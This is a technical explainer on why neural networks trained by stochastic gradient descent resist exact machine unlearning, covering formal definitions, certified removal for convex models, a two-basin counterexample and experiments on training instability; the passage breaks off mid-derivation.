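# Why neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent resist exact unlearning

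## What exact unlearning asks for, and how stochastic gradient descent trains a network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The examples to delete form the forget set, $F$, and the rest of the training data $D$ forms the retain set, $D \setminus F$. Running the original training procedure on the retain set alone gives the retrained model, which is the standard for judging any unlearning method. Exact unlearning means fully matching that standard.

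The problem got its name in 2015, when Cao and Yang argued in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that a system that deletes a record should also undo whatever it computed from that record. Their motives included privacy and security. An attacker can plant examples in a malware detector's training data, and the detector stays weak until their influence is removed. They also gave an everyday example in which a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The lab member kept getting news of the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

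Much of the pressure for unlearning has since come from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data under certain circumstances. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, start from an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their records, but thousands of classifiers had already been trained on them. It is less clear whether a right to erasure covers a model's weights. Ginart and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that continuing to use a model trained on withdrawn data could be illegal under some readings. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add copyright and licensing disputes, where a company may have to give up training data that it had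 no permission to use.

Removing an example's influence is narrower than making the model ignorant of it. A model trained without a particular photograph of a cat will probably still call it a cat because it saw many others, so the unlearned model should too. If the photograph was wrongly labelled "chair" and the network memorised that label, unlearning should change the answer, because a network trained without the photograph would not produce that label. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use this kind of case to separate the influence of particular examples from knowledge of a whole concept. They would call the removal of influence "untraining", while Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the same thing. Both groups agree that a model does not get closer to the retrained model just by refusing to answer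 questions about the forget set.

### Training as a function of data and seed

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which can be collected into a vector $\theta$. For each training example $z$, a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on $z$. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this by many small steps. At step $t$ it draws a random batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples and updates the weights:

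$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights toward lower loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ is the training path, and its last point is the trained model.

Each step computes its gradient at the current weights $\theta_t$, which depend on all the earlier steps. If an example is removed from the batch at step 100, step 101 computes its gradient at slightly different weights, even if its own batch contains nothing from the forget set. The change also affects every step after that. Cao and Yang had already noticed that in iterative learning a single deletion can make every later iteration deviate.

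This is why the most obvious shortcut, recording each batch's contribution to the weights and later subtracting those that involved the forget set, does not achieve exact unlearning. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe a method of this kind, called amnesiac machine learning, and point out that the deleted examples also influenced later steps of training. Subtraction removes their direct contributions but keeps the later updates from other batches, whose gradients the network computed at weights those contributions had already changed.

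Two runs on identical data will also differ, because the starting weights, the order of the examples and any cropping or flipping of images (augmentation) are random. A computer generates all of these choices from one number, the seed. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) treats training as a function $A(D, s)$ of the data $D$ and the seed $s$. With the seed fixed, the function returns the same weights every time, apart from rounding differences between machines, which matter a good deal to anyone who wants to replay a run. If the seed varies, $A(D)$ stands for a distribution of possible models.

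### Three targets

There are now several things that "the same as the retrained model" could mean.

The most literal definition of exact unlearning requires *the same weights under the same random choices*. Given the seed $s$ that produced the model, the unlearning procedure should return exactly $A(D \setminus F, s)$, the weights that same run would have produced without the forget set.

A weaker target is *the same distribution over seeds*, and this is the definition that Ginart and colleagues introduced. Write $U$ for the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model, the data and the forget set. They require that

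$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same probability distribution as". They state it for one deleted example at a time, but the idea carries over to sets. No individual run has to match its own counterfactual. It's enough that the unlearned models, taken over all seeds, are spread out exactly as retrained models would be.

A procedure that reproduces the same weights for every seed also reproduces the same distribution, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose training can end at only two sets of weights, left and right, and half of all seeds lead to each. Deleting a certain training example flips the result for every seed, so every run has the wrong weights after deletion. But the distribution is still half and half, so a procedure that does nothing achieves exact unlearning in the sense of Ginart and colleagues. Real training is far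 less tidy, but this toy case shows that a deletion can change individual runs drastically without changing the distribution. Evidence that individual runs are sensitive is therefore not automatically evidence that the distribution changes.

Cao and Yang used a weaker standard, counting unlearning as complete if the result was consistent with *one of* the models that retraining might have produced. Thudi and colleagues show that this kind of standard guarantees little. Since a step of SGD depends only on the average gradient of its batch, a model's owner can often find other examples with almost the same average and substitute them for the batches that contained the forget set. This gives a training history that leads to practically the same weights without the deleted data, so the owner could declare the model unlearned without changing it. They conclude that unlearning is a property of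 the algorithm that someone ran, and that nobody can determine from the final weights whether it happened. A distribution over seeds is at least a property of an algorithm, so it seems more defensible to compare distributions.

The third target is *approximate closeness*, and it borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's data. An unlearning procedure meets it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

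$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D),D,F) \in S] + \delta.$$

$S$ can be thought of as a test for models that once saw the forget set, which raises an alarm when a model's weights fall in $S$. If the alarm goes off for 1% of models retrained without the forget set, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it can go off for at most about 1.1% of unlearned models, plus $\delta$, so the test is close to worthless. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. The small number $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the bound given by $\varepsilon$ doesn't hold. Setting both numbers to zero requires the two distributions to be equal, which is exact unlearning. A method is called certified unlearning if there is a proof that it meets the two inequalities.

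Unlearning needs to do more than bring the weights close to the retrained ones, because nearby weights can still reveal the deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model in which each weight responds to exactly one training example and stays at zero if that example is absent. If an unlearning method shrinks a deleted example's weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can still tell that the example was in the training data.

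The usual remedy is to add noise. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) describe first proving a bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, then adding enough Gaussian noise to mask that distance. The noise has to grow in proportion to the bound, so if the best provable bound is very large, a certificate is still possible, but the noise it requires will ruin the model.

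### What instability gets in the way of

A network can unlearn exactly even if its training is sensitive to its data. Discarding the model and retraining on the retain set with fresh random choices produces a draw from exactly the right distribution. Retraining with the old seed, and a fixed rule for filling the gaps in the batches, reaches the literal target too. Ginart and colleagues note that every learning algorithm supports deletion by retraining, so the difficulty is computational.

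People want a shortcut, and most shortcuts start from the finished weights. *SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists nine papers on exact unlearning through full or partial retraining. Its categories of approximate methods without proof add up to 98 papers. Another 25 papers offer certificates, but only 11 of those are for the kind of loss that deep networks have. The best-known exact method, SISA, instead changes how training works. It splits the data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one shard's model. The drawback is that this produces a collection of models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

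Shortcuts can be exact when training is stable, meaning that a small change to the data changes the outcome only slightly. Ginart and colleagues built one for k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around movable centres. Each centre is an average of many points, so losing one point barely shifts it. They rounded the centres to a coarse grid at every iteration and kept a record. On a deletion request, the algorithm checks whether removing the point would have changed any rounded centre. Usually it wouldn't have, so the whole run would have come out the same and the result can be kept. Otherwise the algorithm retrains. Over 1,000 deletions, this was more than 580 times faster than ordinary k-means on one dataset, but only about twice as fast on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that had the most dimensions relative to its number of examples of the datasets tested. Ginart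 and colleagues expected rounding to work best where parameters are few compared with data, whereas deep networks tend to have many parameters compared with data.

The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. Training is like a ball rolling downhill. If the loss is convex, the landscape has no separate valleys. If it is strongly convex, the ground also curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount, forming a bowl with one lowest point. Deleting an example slightly changes the bowl's shape and moves its lowest point, but a ball released anywhere still rolls to the new lowest point. A deep network's landscape has ridges and many valleys, so a slight tilt of the ground may send a ball that starts near a ridge down the other side.

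Each valley, or connected region of low loss, is called a basin. To test whether two trained networks share a basin, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. A rise in loss between the two ends is called a loss barrier. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses barriers and other measures to show that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This effect fades quickly as training goes on.

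The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the ground curves in each direction, and with it one can put rough numbers on the picture. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the original run and the run without the forget set, and suppose that from step $t$ on, both see the same batches. While the gap is small,

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. Take a learning rate of 0.1. In a direction where the ground curves upward with curvature 1, every step multiplies the gap by 0.9, and after 100 steps less than a thirty-thousandth of it remains. Where the ground curves downward just as strongly, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps enlarge the gap nearly 14,000 times. (The approximation will have broken down before then if the gap wasn't tiny to begin with.) Mu and Klabjan make the same division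 in their proofs, treating SGD as contracting on strongly convex losses and as possibly expanding on non-convex ones.

An unlearning method that starts from the finished weights can measure the slope and curvature of the loss there. If the loss is convex, that is enough to work out where the minimum moves when the forget set is removed, and this approach gives guarantees for convex models. If the loss has many valleys, the measurements describe only the one where training ended. When training without the forget set would have ended in a different valley, the local slope and curvature don't indicate that, and a more accurate local step only gets closer to the wrong minimum. The method then misses the literal target, which is the weights that retraining would have produced. It may still match the distribution of retrained weights, provided that retraining would have reached the valleys in the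 same proportions as the original training and the method gives the right distribution within each one.

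## Deleting an example from a convex model, and where the proof fails for a network

Some models can unlearn exactly from their finished weights, and the simplest of them is an average. Take a model with a single weight $w$ that trains on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$ for each number $x$. The total loss is lowest at the mean, so training ends at $w=5$. If the 8 has to go, the retained loss is

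$$\tfrac12(w-2)^2+\tfrac12(w-4)^2+\tfrac12(w-6)^2.$$

The loss on the remaining examples, 2, 4 and 6, has slope $3+1-1=3$ at $w=5$ and curvature 3 everywhere. A Newton update subtracts the slope divided by the curvature from the weight, which gives $5-3/3=4$. This is the mean of the remaining examples, so a single step has produced the retrained model.

The step lands exactly on the minimum because the loss is quadratic. Its curvature never changes, so the slope at any point fixes the distance to the bottom. In a model with many weights the gradient takes the place of the slope, the Hessian takes the place of the curvature, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian takes the place of dividing:

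$$\theta^- = \hat\theta - H^{-1}\nabla L'(\hat\theta) = \hat\theta + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

$\hat\theta$ is the trained weights, $L'$ is the retained loss, $H$ is the Hessian of $L'$ at $\hat\theta$, and $\Delta$ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss. The two forms agree because the gradients of the retained and deleted examples cancel at the minimum of the full loss. In the example above, the number 8 has slope $5-8=-3$, and the remaining numbers have a combined slope of $+3$. Statisticians call the shift $H^{-1}\Delta$ the influence function of the example.

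### Certified removal from a linear classifier

Guo and colleagues turned this update into a certified method for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Their training loss is a sum over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda n}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\lambda n$ in every direction. Because logistic loss isn't quadratic, the Newton update slightly misses the minimum that retraining would reach. To certify the result, they need an upper bound on this error.

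It helps to work out first how far the minimum itself moves. Suppose no single example's gradient is ever longer than $C$. At the trained weights the retained loss has gradient $-\Delta$, which is at most $2C$ long: up to $C$ from the deleted example and up to $C$ from its share of the penalty. The retained loss still curves upward by at least $\lambda(n-1)$ in every direction, so at a distance $r$ from its minimum the gradient must be at least $\lambda(n-1)r$ long. Putting the two together gives

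$$\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\| \le \frac{2C}{\lambda(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\theta'$ stands for the retrained weights. One example pulls on the weights with a force that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, while the bowl formed by all the others gets stiffer with every example added. That is why the minimum moves only by order $1/n$.

The Newton step obeys the same bound. Over such a short step the Hessian hardly changes, and Guo and colleagues show that the gradient left over after it satisfies

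$$\|\nabla L'(\theta^-)\| \le \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)},$$

where $\gamma$ limits how quickly the second derivative of the loss can change. Dividing by the stiffness $\lambda(n-1)$ once more turns this into a distance from the retrained weights, which is of order $1/n^2$. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a million retained examples, deleting one example moves the minimum by at most 0.0002, and after the Newton update at most 0.000001 remains.

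Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, give a version of the first bound that depends on the content of the deleted data. In the strongly convex case, the distance between the two minima is at most the length of the forget set's gradient (penalty included) at the retrained model, multiplied by the deleted fraction of the dataset and divided by the strength of the penalty. That length is small when the retrained model already predicts the deleted examples well, so the bound is smaller for redundant examples than for surprising ones.

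The direction of the leftover gradient could reveal the deleted example, even if the gradient is short. Guo and colleagues hide the direction by adding noise to the training objective, a random linear term $b\cdot\theta$ drawn once before training. Suppose the Newton update leaves a gradient $u$. The updated weights then exactly minimise the retained loss with $b-u$ in place of $b$, so retraining would have produced the same weights if the random draw had been $b-u$. When $u$ is short compared with the spread of $b$, the two draws are almost equally likely, and the ratio of their probabilities gives the certificate's $\varepsilon$. For squared loss, $u$ is zero, so the method needs no noise and $\varepsilon=0$, as with the average.

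The leftover gradients of successive deletions add up, so the method keeps a running total of bounds on their size and retrains from scratch when the total reaches a limit set by the noise. More noise allows more deletions but lowers accuracy. On photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset, a classifier that could handle more than 10,000 deletions at $\varepsilon=1$ had an accuracy of 83.3%, against 88.6% for one that didn't support deletion. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. In a simpler test, telling handwritten 3s from 8s, removing oddly shaped digits changed the weights most.

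The bounds are loose. On the same digits, a bound that Guo and colleagues compute from the actual data is several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, and the true leftover gradient is much smaller still.

The LSUN classifier was a linear model trained on features from a deep network, which had itself been trained on a billion Instagram images and a public dataset. The proof covers only the linear model. That is enough in the common case where the deleted photographs were never used to train the deep network. When the network does learn from private data, Guo and colleagues train it with differential privacy, so that its weights hardly depend on any one example, and delete examples only from the last layer. On photographs of house numbers at $\varepsilon\approx0.1$, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when the whole network was trained with differential privacy.

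Deletion can be harder even in convex models if they have many parameters. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, let the number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of examples, and find that one Newton step no longer suffices to delete a single point. They hide the remaining error with noise whose typical length is proportional to the number of parameters, and after one step the error is so large that the noise needed to hide it would spoil the predictions. A second step fixes this with little extra computation, but the result shows that the usual $1/n$ reasoning relies heavily on having far more examples than parameters, which deep networks often don't have.

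More steps also help when the two minima are far apart. Doikov and Koloskova take repeated, damped Newton steps and then add noise, with less of it in directions where the retained examples vary most. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Their guarantees are for linear models with losses such as logistic and exponential loss.

### Two runs with the same seed

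All of these proofs compare minima. SGD often stops before it reaches a minimum, so a proof about SGD has to follow the path it takes. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) did this in *Train faster, generalize better*, where they studied why networks do nearly as well on new data as on their training data. One explanation is that no single example has much effect on the result. The same calculation gives an upper limit on how far a correction has to move the weights to unlearn an example.

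The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and visit the data in the same order. Their datasets each have $n$ examples and differ in exactly one. Let $r_t$ be the distance between the two sets of weights after $t$ steps, so $r_0=0$. In the simplest version, each step uses one randomly chosen example, and there are two cases.

With probability $1-1/n$ both runs see the same example, and the step multiplies the gap by at most some factor $\rho$ that depends on the curvature. With probability $1/n$ the runs see different examples. Each gradient is at most $C$ long and the learning rate is $\eta$, so the step adds at most $2\eta C$ to the gap. On average over seeds, then,

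$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] \le \rho\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \frac{2\eta C}{n}.$$

The rest of the argument depends on $\rho$. The table gives its value for a small enough learning rate and the result of summing the recursion over $T$ steps at a constant rate.

| Loss | Factor $\rho$ per step | Expected gap after $T$ steps, at most | What 1,000 steps at $\eta=0.01$ do to an existing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, curvature at least $\mu$ | $1-\eta\mu$ | $\dfrac{2C}{\mu n}$ | $\mu=0.1$: shrink it to about 0.37 of its size |
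| Convex | $1$ | $\dfrac{2C\eta T}{n}$ | Curvature 0: keep it as it is |
| Non-convex, curvature between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ | $1+\eta\beta$ | $\dfrac{2C}{\beta n}\left[(1+\eta\beta)^T-1\right]$ | Curvature $-1$: multiply it by about 21,000 |

On a strongly convex loss, each contribution to the gap shrinks as training continues, so the gap never exceeds a fixed limit. On a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the contributions add up, but none of them grows. On a non-convex loss, they compound, and those from the start of training compound the longest. With 10,000 examples and $C=1$, the numbers in the last column give bounds of 0.002, 0.002 and about 4.2 respectively. The first bound stays at 0.002 however long training lasts, while the second grows with the number of steps.

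The figure of 21,000 is a worst case, not a measurement. To reach it, the gap would have to point in the direction where the loss curves downward most steeply at all 1,000 steps, and the loss would have to keep curving downward there. The factor $1+\eta\beta$ applies even if the loss curves upward along most of the path, because the proof uses only the largest possible curvature.

Hardt and colleagues also tested this by training image networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, in pairs that shared a seed and differed in one training example. The distance between the two sets of weights grew less than proportionally with the number of steps, even where the theory gives an exponential bound, and they call their bounds pessimistic. Golatkar and colleagues likewise describe bounds of this type as often loose. On ImageNet, the weights moved apart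 considerably faster when the swapped example came at the start of each epoch (a full pass over the data) than at the end.

Hardt and colleagues' best non-convex bound applies when the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as $c/t$. The expected difference in loss on any example is then of order $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$, which is far better than exponential. The proof relies on the fact that a run probably won't meet the differing example for some time, and by then the steps are smaller. The chance of meeting it within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and for those runs the proof assumes the largest possible difference in loss. This works for an average over seeds, but it gives less assurance to someone who wants an example removed from one particular model, since that model's run may have met the example early. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so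 it meets the differing example immediately, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

A loose upper bound means only that this approach gives no useful guarantee, not that networks are unstable. Certificates for non-convex losses exist, including those of Mu and Klabjan, who return to an earlier checkpoint and add noise, but their bounds include the same expansion.

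### A loss with two basins

Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses among the cases their method doesn't support. They suggest that one might need to study the loss surface locally and show that deleting a point doesn't move the model out of its local optimum. A loss with a single weight is enough to see what can go wrong. Let the retained loss be

$$L'(w)=\frac{(w^2-1)^2}{4}+0.0005\,w,$$

and let the deleted example add $-0.001w$, so that the full loss is $(w^2-1)^2/4-0.0005w$. Both have one basin near $-1$ and another near $+1$, with a ridge between them close to zero. The example tilts the ground very slightly to the right, and without it the ground tilts just as slightly to the left.

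Training starts at $w=0$ with small steps. With the example in the data, the initial slope is $-0.0005$, so the weight slowly increases and ends at about 1.00025. Without the example, the initial slope is $+0.0005$ and the weight ends at about $-1.00025$. The curvature near $w=0$ is $-1$, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each step there multiplies the gap between the two runs by 1.01, and the runs take about 700 steps to get halfway to their opposite minima. After that, the curvature becomes positive and the gap levels off at about 2.

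A Newton update on the retained loss starts from the trained weight, 1.00025, where the slope is 0.001 and the curvature is about 2. It moves the weight by $-0.0005$, to 0.99975, which is almost exactly a local minimum of the retained loss. The remaining gradient is less than a millionth. On a strongly convex loss with a similar curvature, that would prove that the weight was within a millionth of the retrained one, but here it is 2 away. The error is also hard to detect from the loss, because the two basins differ in depth by only 0.001.

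The starting point $w=0$ is a special case. The top of the ridge is at about $-0.0005$ with the example and about $+0.0005$ without it, and only runs that start between those two points change basin. If the start is uniformly random on $[-1,1]$, that is about one run in 2,000.

The distribution therefore hardly changes. About 50.025% of runs end on the right with the example, and about 49.975% without it. An unlearning procedure that applies the Newton update to whatever model it gets will put each model at the bottom of its own basin, leaving the proportions between the basins wrong by 0.05 percentage points. Apart from the Newton update's tiny error, which a little noise would hide, the procedure meets the approximate target with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.0005$, even though its answer is completely wrong for the one run in 2,000 that should have changed basin.

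How far the distribution moves depends on how many runs start near a ridge. If the starts are uniform on $[-0.001,0.001]$ instead, half of the runs change basin and the share ending on the right falls from 75% to 25%. If every run starts at exactly zero, every run changes basin, and the distributions of original and retrained models don't overlap.

A deep network has a vast number of weights, presumably many ridges, and random batches that perturb each run. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny disturbances early in training make runs diverge, which suggests that far more than one run in 2,000 is sensitive. The distribution may still change little, because about as many runs could enter a basin as leave it, whereas in the one-weight example every run that changes basin goes from right to left.

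### What the convex proofs take for granted

The proof most obviously assumes that the loss has a single minimum. A network's loss has many, if only because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. Without a unique minimum, a small residual gradient shows only that the weights are near some stationary point of the loss on the retained data.

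The Newton update also needs the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) find that this condition often fails because the Hessians of trained networks tend to have many eigenvalues (the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions) at or near zero. In a small image network they trained on pictures of clothing, the number of directions with non-zero curvature fell during training. A Hessian with zero eigenvalues has no inverse, so the update cannot be computed as it stands.

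The standard workarounds, a pseudoinverse and damping, have their own problems. A pseudoinverse ignores directions with exactly zero curvature and divides the gradient by the curvature in the rest. If the gradient in some direction is 0.001 and the curvature is 0.000001, the step in that direction is 1,000, far outside the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Damping adds a constant to every curvature before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the same step is only about 0.1, but its size now depends mainly on the chosen constant. Bui and colleagues report that either workaround can wreck the model without careful tuning.

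Their own method adds a penalty on the cube of the distance moved, which sets the damping automatically, and it performs about as well as the best existing methods. The penalty solves the numerical problem but doesn't address the choice of basin, because they define success as matching the retrained model and treat that model as unique.

Negative curvature causes a different failure, in which a Newton update moves the weight uphill to the nearest point where the slope is zero. At $w=0$ on the ridge of the two-basin loss, the retained slope is $0.0005$ and the curvature is $-1$. The update therefore moves the weight to $0-0.0005/(-1)=+0.0005$, the top of the ridge.

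Finally, the convex proofs rely on the trained weights no longer depending on their initial values. Golatkar and colleagues show this by deriving an exact correction for quadratic losses that works at any point in training, provided the steps are very small. The correction contains terms that shrink exponentially with training time, and it reduces to the Newton update only once those terms have vanished.

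In the averaging example, suppose the weight starts at $w=0$ and moves continuously down the loss for half a unit of time. Training on all four numbers then gives $5(1-e^{-2})\approx4.32$, and training on only 2, 4 and 6 gives $4(1-e^{-1.5})\approx3.11$. A Newton update on the retained loss jumps to the minimum at 4 however long training ran, but retraining for half a unit of time would not have reached it.

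With a strongly convex loss, longer training removes the influence of the starting weights. In a direction with zero curvature it never does, because the gradient doesn't pull the weights toward any particular point, and networks have many such directions. Where a network ends up along them, and which basin it ends up in, can depend on its starting weights however long it trains.

### Measuring each example's pull

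The work closest to real training so far gives up the assumption that training has converged. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, also drop the worst-case gradient length. The recursion of Hardt and colleagues allows every example the same maximum pull $C$, though most examples pull far less. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé replace $C$ with the pull of the particular example that someone wants to delete. At step $k$ of full-batch training, the sensitivity of example $i$ is

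$$\Delta_{i,k}=\eta\,\|\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_k)\|,$$

the distance by which that example moves the weights in that step. If every later step multiplies a gap by at most $c\le1$, then after $T$ steps the gap between the actual run and the run without the example is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}c^{\,T-1-k}\,\Delta_{i,k}.$$

When training has no randomness, the trainer can update this sum during training by storing one number per example. When a deletion request arrives, the method takes $K$ further gradient steps on the retain set and adds noise in proportion to the sum, so a model that receives no requests gets no noise.

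The certificate compares the result with a model trained without the example and then put through the same noisy steps, which is a slightly different standard from plain retraining. The amount of noise also reveals something about how influential the deleted example was. Benarroch and colleagues limit this leak by rounding the noise up to one of a few fixed levels, which discloses less than three bits in their experiments.

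They tested the approach on estimating depth from photographs of rooms. They trained only a linear model, on features from a frozen network, using 38,400 image patches and adding noise at every step. The noise level that would cover every patch was a median of 11 times the level needed to delete a given patch, and at least twice that level for 98.9% of patches. At a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the typical depth error after a deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 4.5 metres when all patches shared one noise level.

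The same experiment shows that Guo and colleagues' certificate weakens when training stops early. Their update assumes that the gradient of the full loss has reached zero, so any remainder adds directly to the leftover gradient. After 1,000 training steps the certificate had an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything, and it became competitive with the per-example method only after about 5,000 steps. The per-example method gave an $\varepsilon$ between roughly 1 and 10 throughout.

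The condition $c\le1$ holds for smooth convex losses with a suitable learning rate, and Benarroch and colleagues' proofs cover only such contractive training. When training is noisy, their full guarantee covers only linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where they can calculate the likely size of each pull in advance. They say the main obstacle to doing the same for deep models is controlling these sensitivities when training is non-linear. We can also record how hard an example pulls on a network at each step, at least when training is deterministic, but we lack a limit on how much the later steps enlarge each pull. If $c$ were 1.01, a pull at the first of 1,000 steps would be multiplied by about 21,000 in the sum, and the noise would have to grow with it.

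## Changing a single weight early in training

Researchers can measure how much later training amplifies a small change to the weights by disturbing a network slightly, continuing to train it, and comparing the result with a copy trained without the disturbance. Nobody designed these experiments to study unlearning, but they bear directly on it because a deletion also starts as a small change to the weights.

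The method grew out of a simpler one. Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin (2020) trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end with different data orders and augmentation. They then measured the loss barrier between the results. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this procedure under its original name, instability analysis. If the barrier is close to zero, the loss stays low along the straight line between the two networks, a property called linear mode connectivity. Copies that split at the start of training ended up with a barrier between them, while copies that split after an early period didn't. Fort and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of experiment, and this work led researchers to divide training into an early chaotic phase and a later stable one. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment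 and finds that the split doesn't have to come very late in training for the copies to end up connected.

In these experiments the copies are trained with different random choices at every step after the split, so a barrier could come from thousands of small differences adding up. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested a single small difference instead. They trained an image network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping every random choice the same but changing one starting weight by a single bit in the second run. In their example this changes the weight by about $5\times10^{-10}$. After three epochs one network had an accuracy of 31% and the other 41%. Both ended at about 90%, but pairs of networks that differed in this way gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7%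 for networks with entirely different random choices.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) got the same result by multiplying one random weight by 1.001.

| Experiment by | Network and data | Change to one weight | Predictions that differ | Predictions that differ when all random choices do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | 14-layer image network, CIFAR-10 | One bit | 10.6% | 10.7% |
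| Summers and Dinneen | 18-layer image network, ImageNet | One bit | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | One bit | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Small image network, MNIST | One bit | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| Jordan | Image network, CIFAR-10, 128 epochs | Multiplied by 1.001 | 5.14% | 5.19% |

The small change was clearly less disruptive than a new seed only on MNIST, the easiest of these tasks. Linear models behaved as expected from the convex proofs. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, its weights stayed close to those of the unchanged model throughout training, and no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

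### One disturbance and nothing else

Disagreement between predictions doesn't reveal whether two runs ended in different basins. Kwok and colleagues designed their experiment to find that out, and to see how the answer depends on when the disturbance happens. They train a network to step $t$, copy it, and disturb one copy:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The vector $\varepsilon$ is scaled to the typical length of the network's initial weight vector, so $\sigma=0.01$ changes the weights by about 1% of their initial length. Both copies then train to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without a disturbance the two copies come out identical, so any difference at the end must come from $\sigma\varepsilon$.

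The disturbance is either batch or Gaussian. A batch disturbance points along the gradient of a freshly drawn batch, as if the network had taken one extra training step. A Gaussian disturbance is random noise scaled across layers in the same proportions as the initial weights, so it includes directions that training would be unlikely to take.

At the end they compare the copies in four ways. The simplest is the distance $\|\theta_T-\theta'_T\|$ between the weights. Next comes the loss barrier,

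$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L(\alpha\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\theta'_T)-\alpha L(\theta_T)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta'_T)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the training loss. This is how far the loss on the line between the copies rises above a straight line drawn between their two losses. On a convex loss it can never be positive, so a positive barrier proves that the copies don't share a convex region. (A zero barrier doesn't strictly prove that they do, but Kwok and colleagues assume it.) They stick to straight lines because earlier work suggests that curved paths of low loss connect most or even all minima, in which case a test that allowed curves would put nearly every network in the same basin.

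For the third measure, they reorder the neurons of one copy to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, then measure the barrier again. Without this reordering, two copies that compute the same function and differ only in the order of their neurons could look far apart. The last measure compares the outputs of the final internal block on the same images and expresses their similarity as an angle, which is zero when the two representations match.

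### How close this comes to deleting an example

Suppose that training follows its original random choices, but that at step $t$ another example $z'$ takes the place of the deleted example $z$. Right after that step, the two runs differ by

$$\theta'_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta}{b}\big(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)-\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\big).$$

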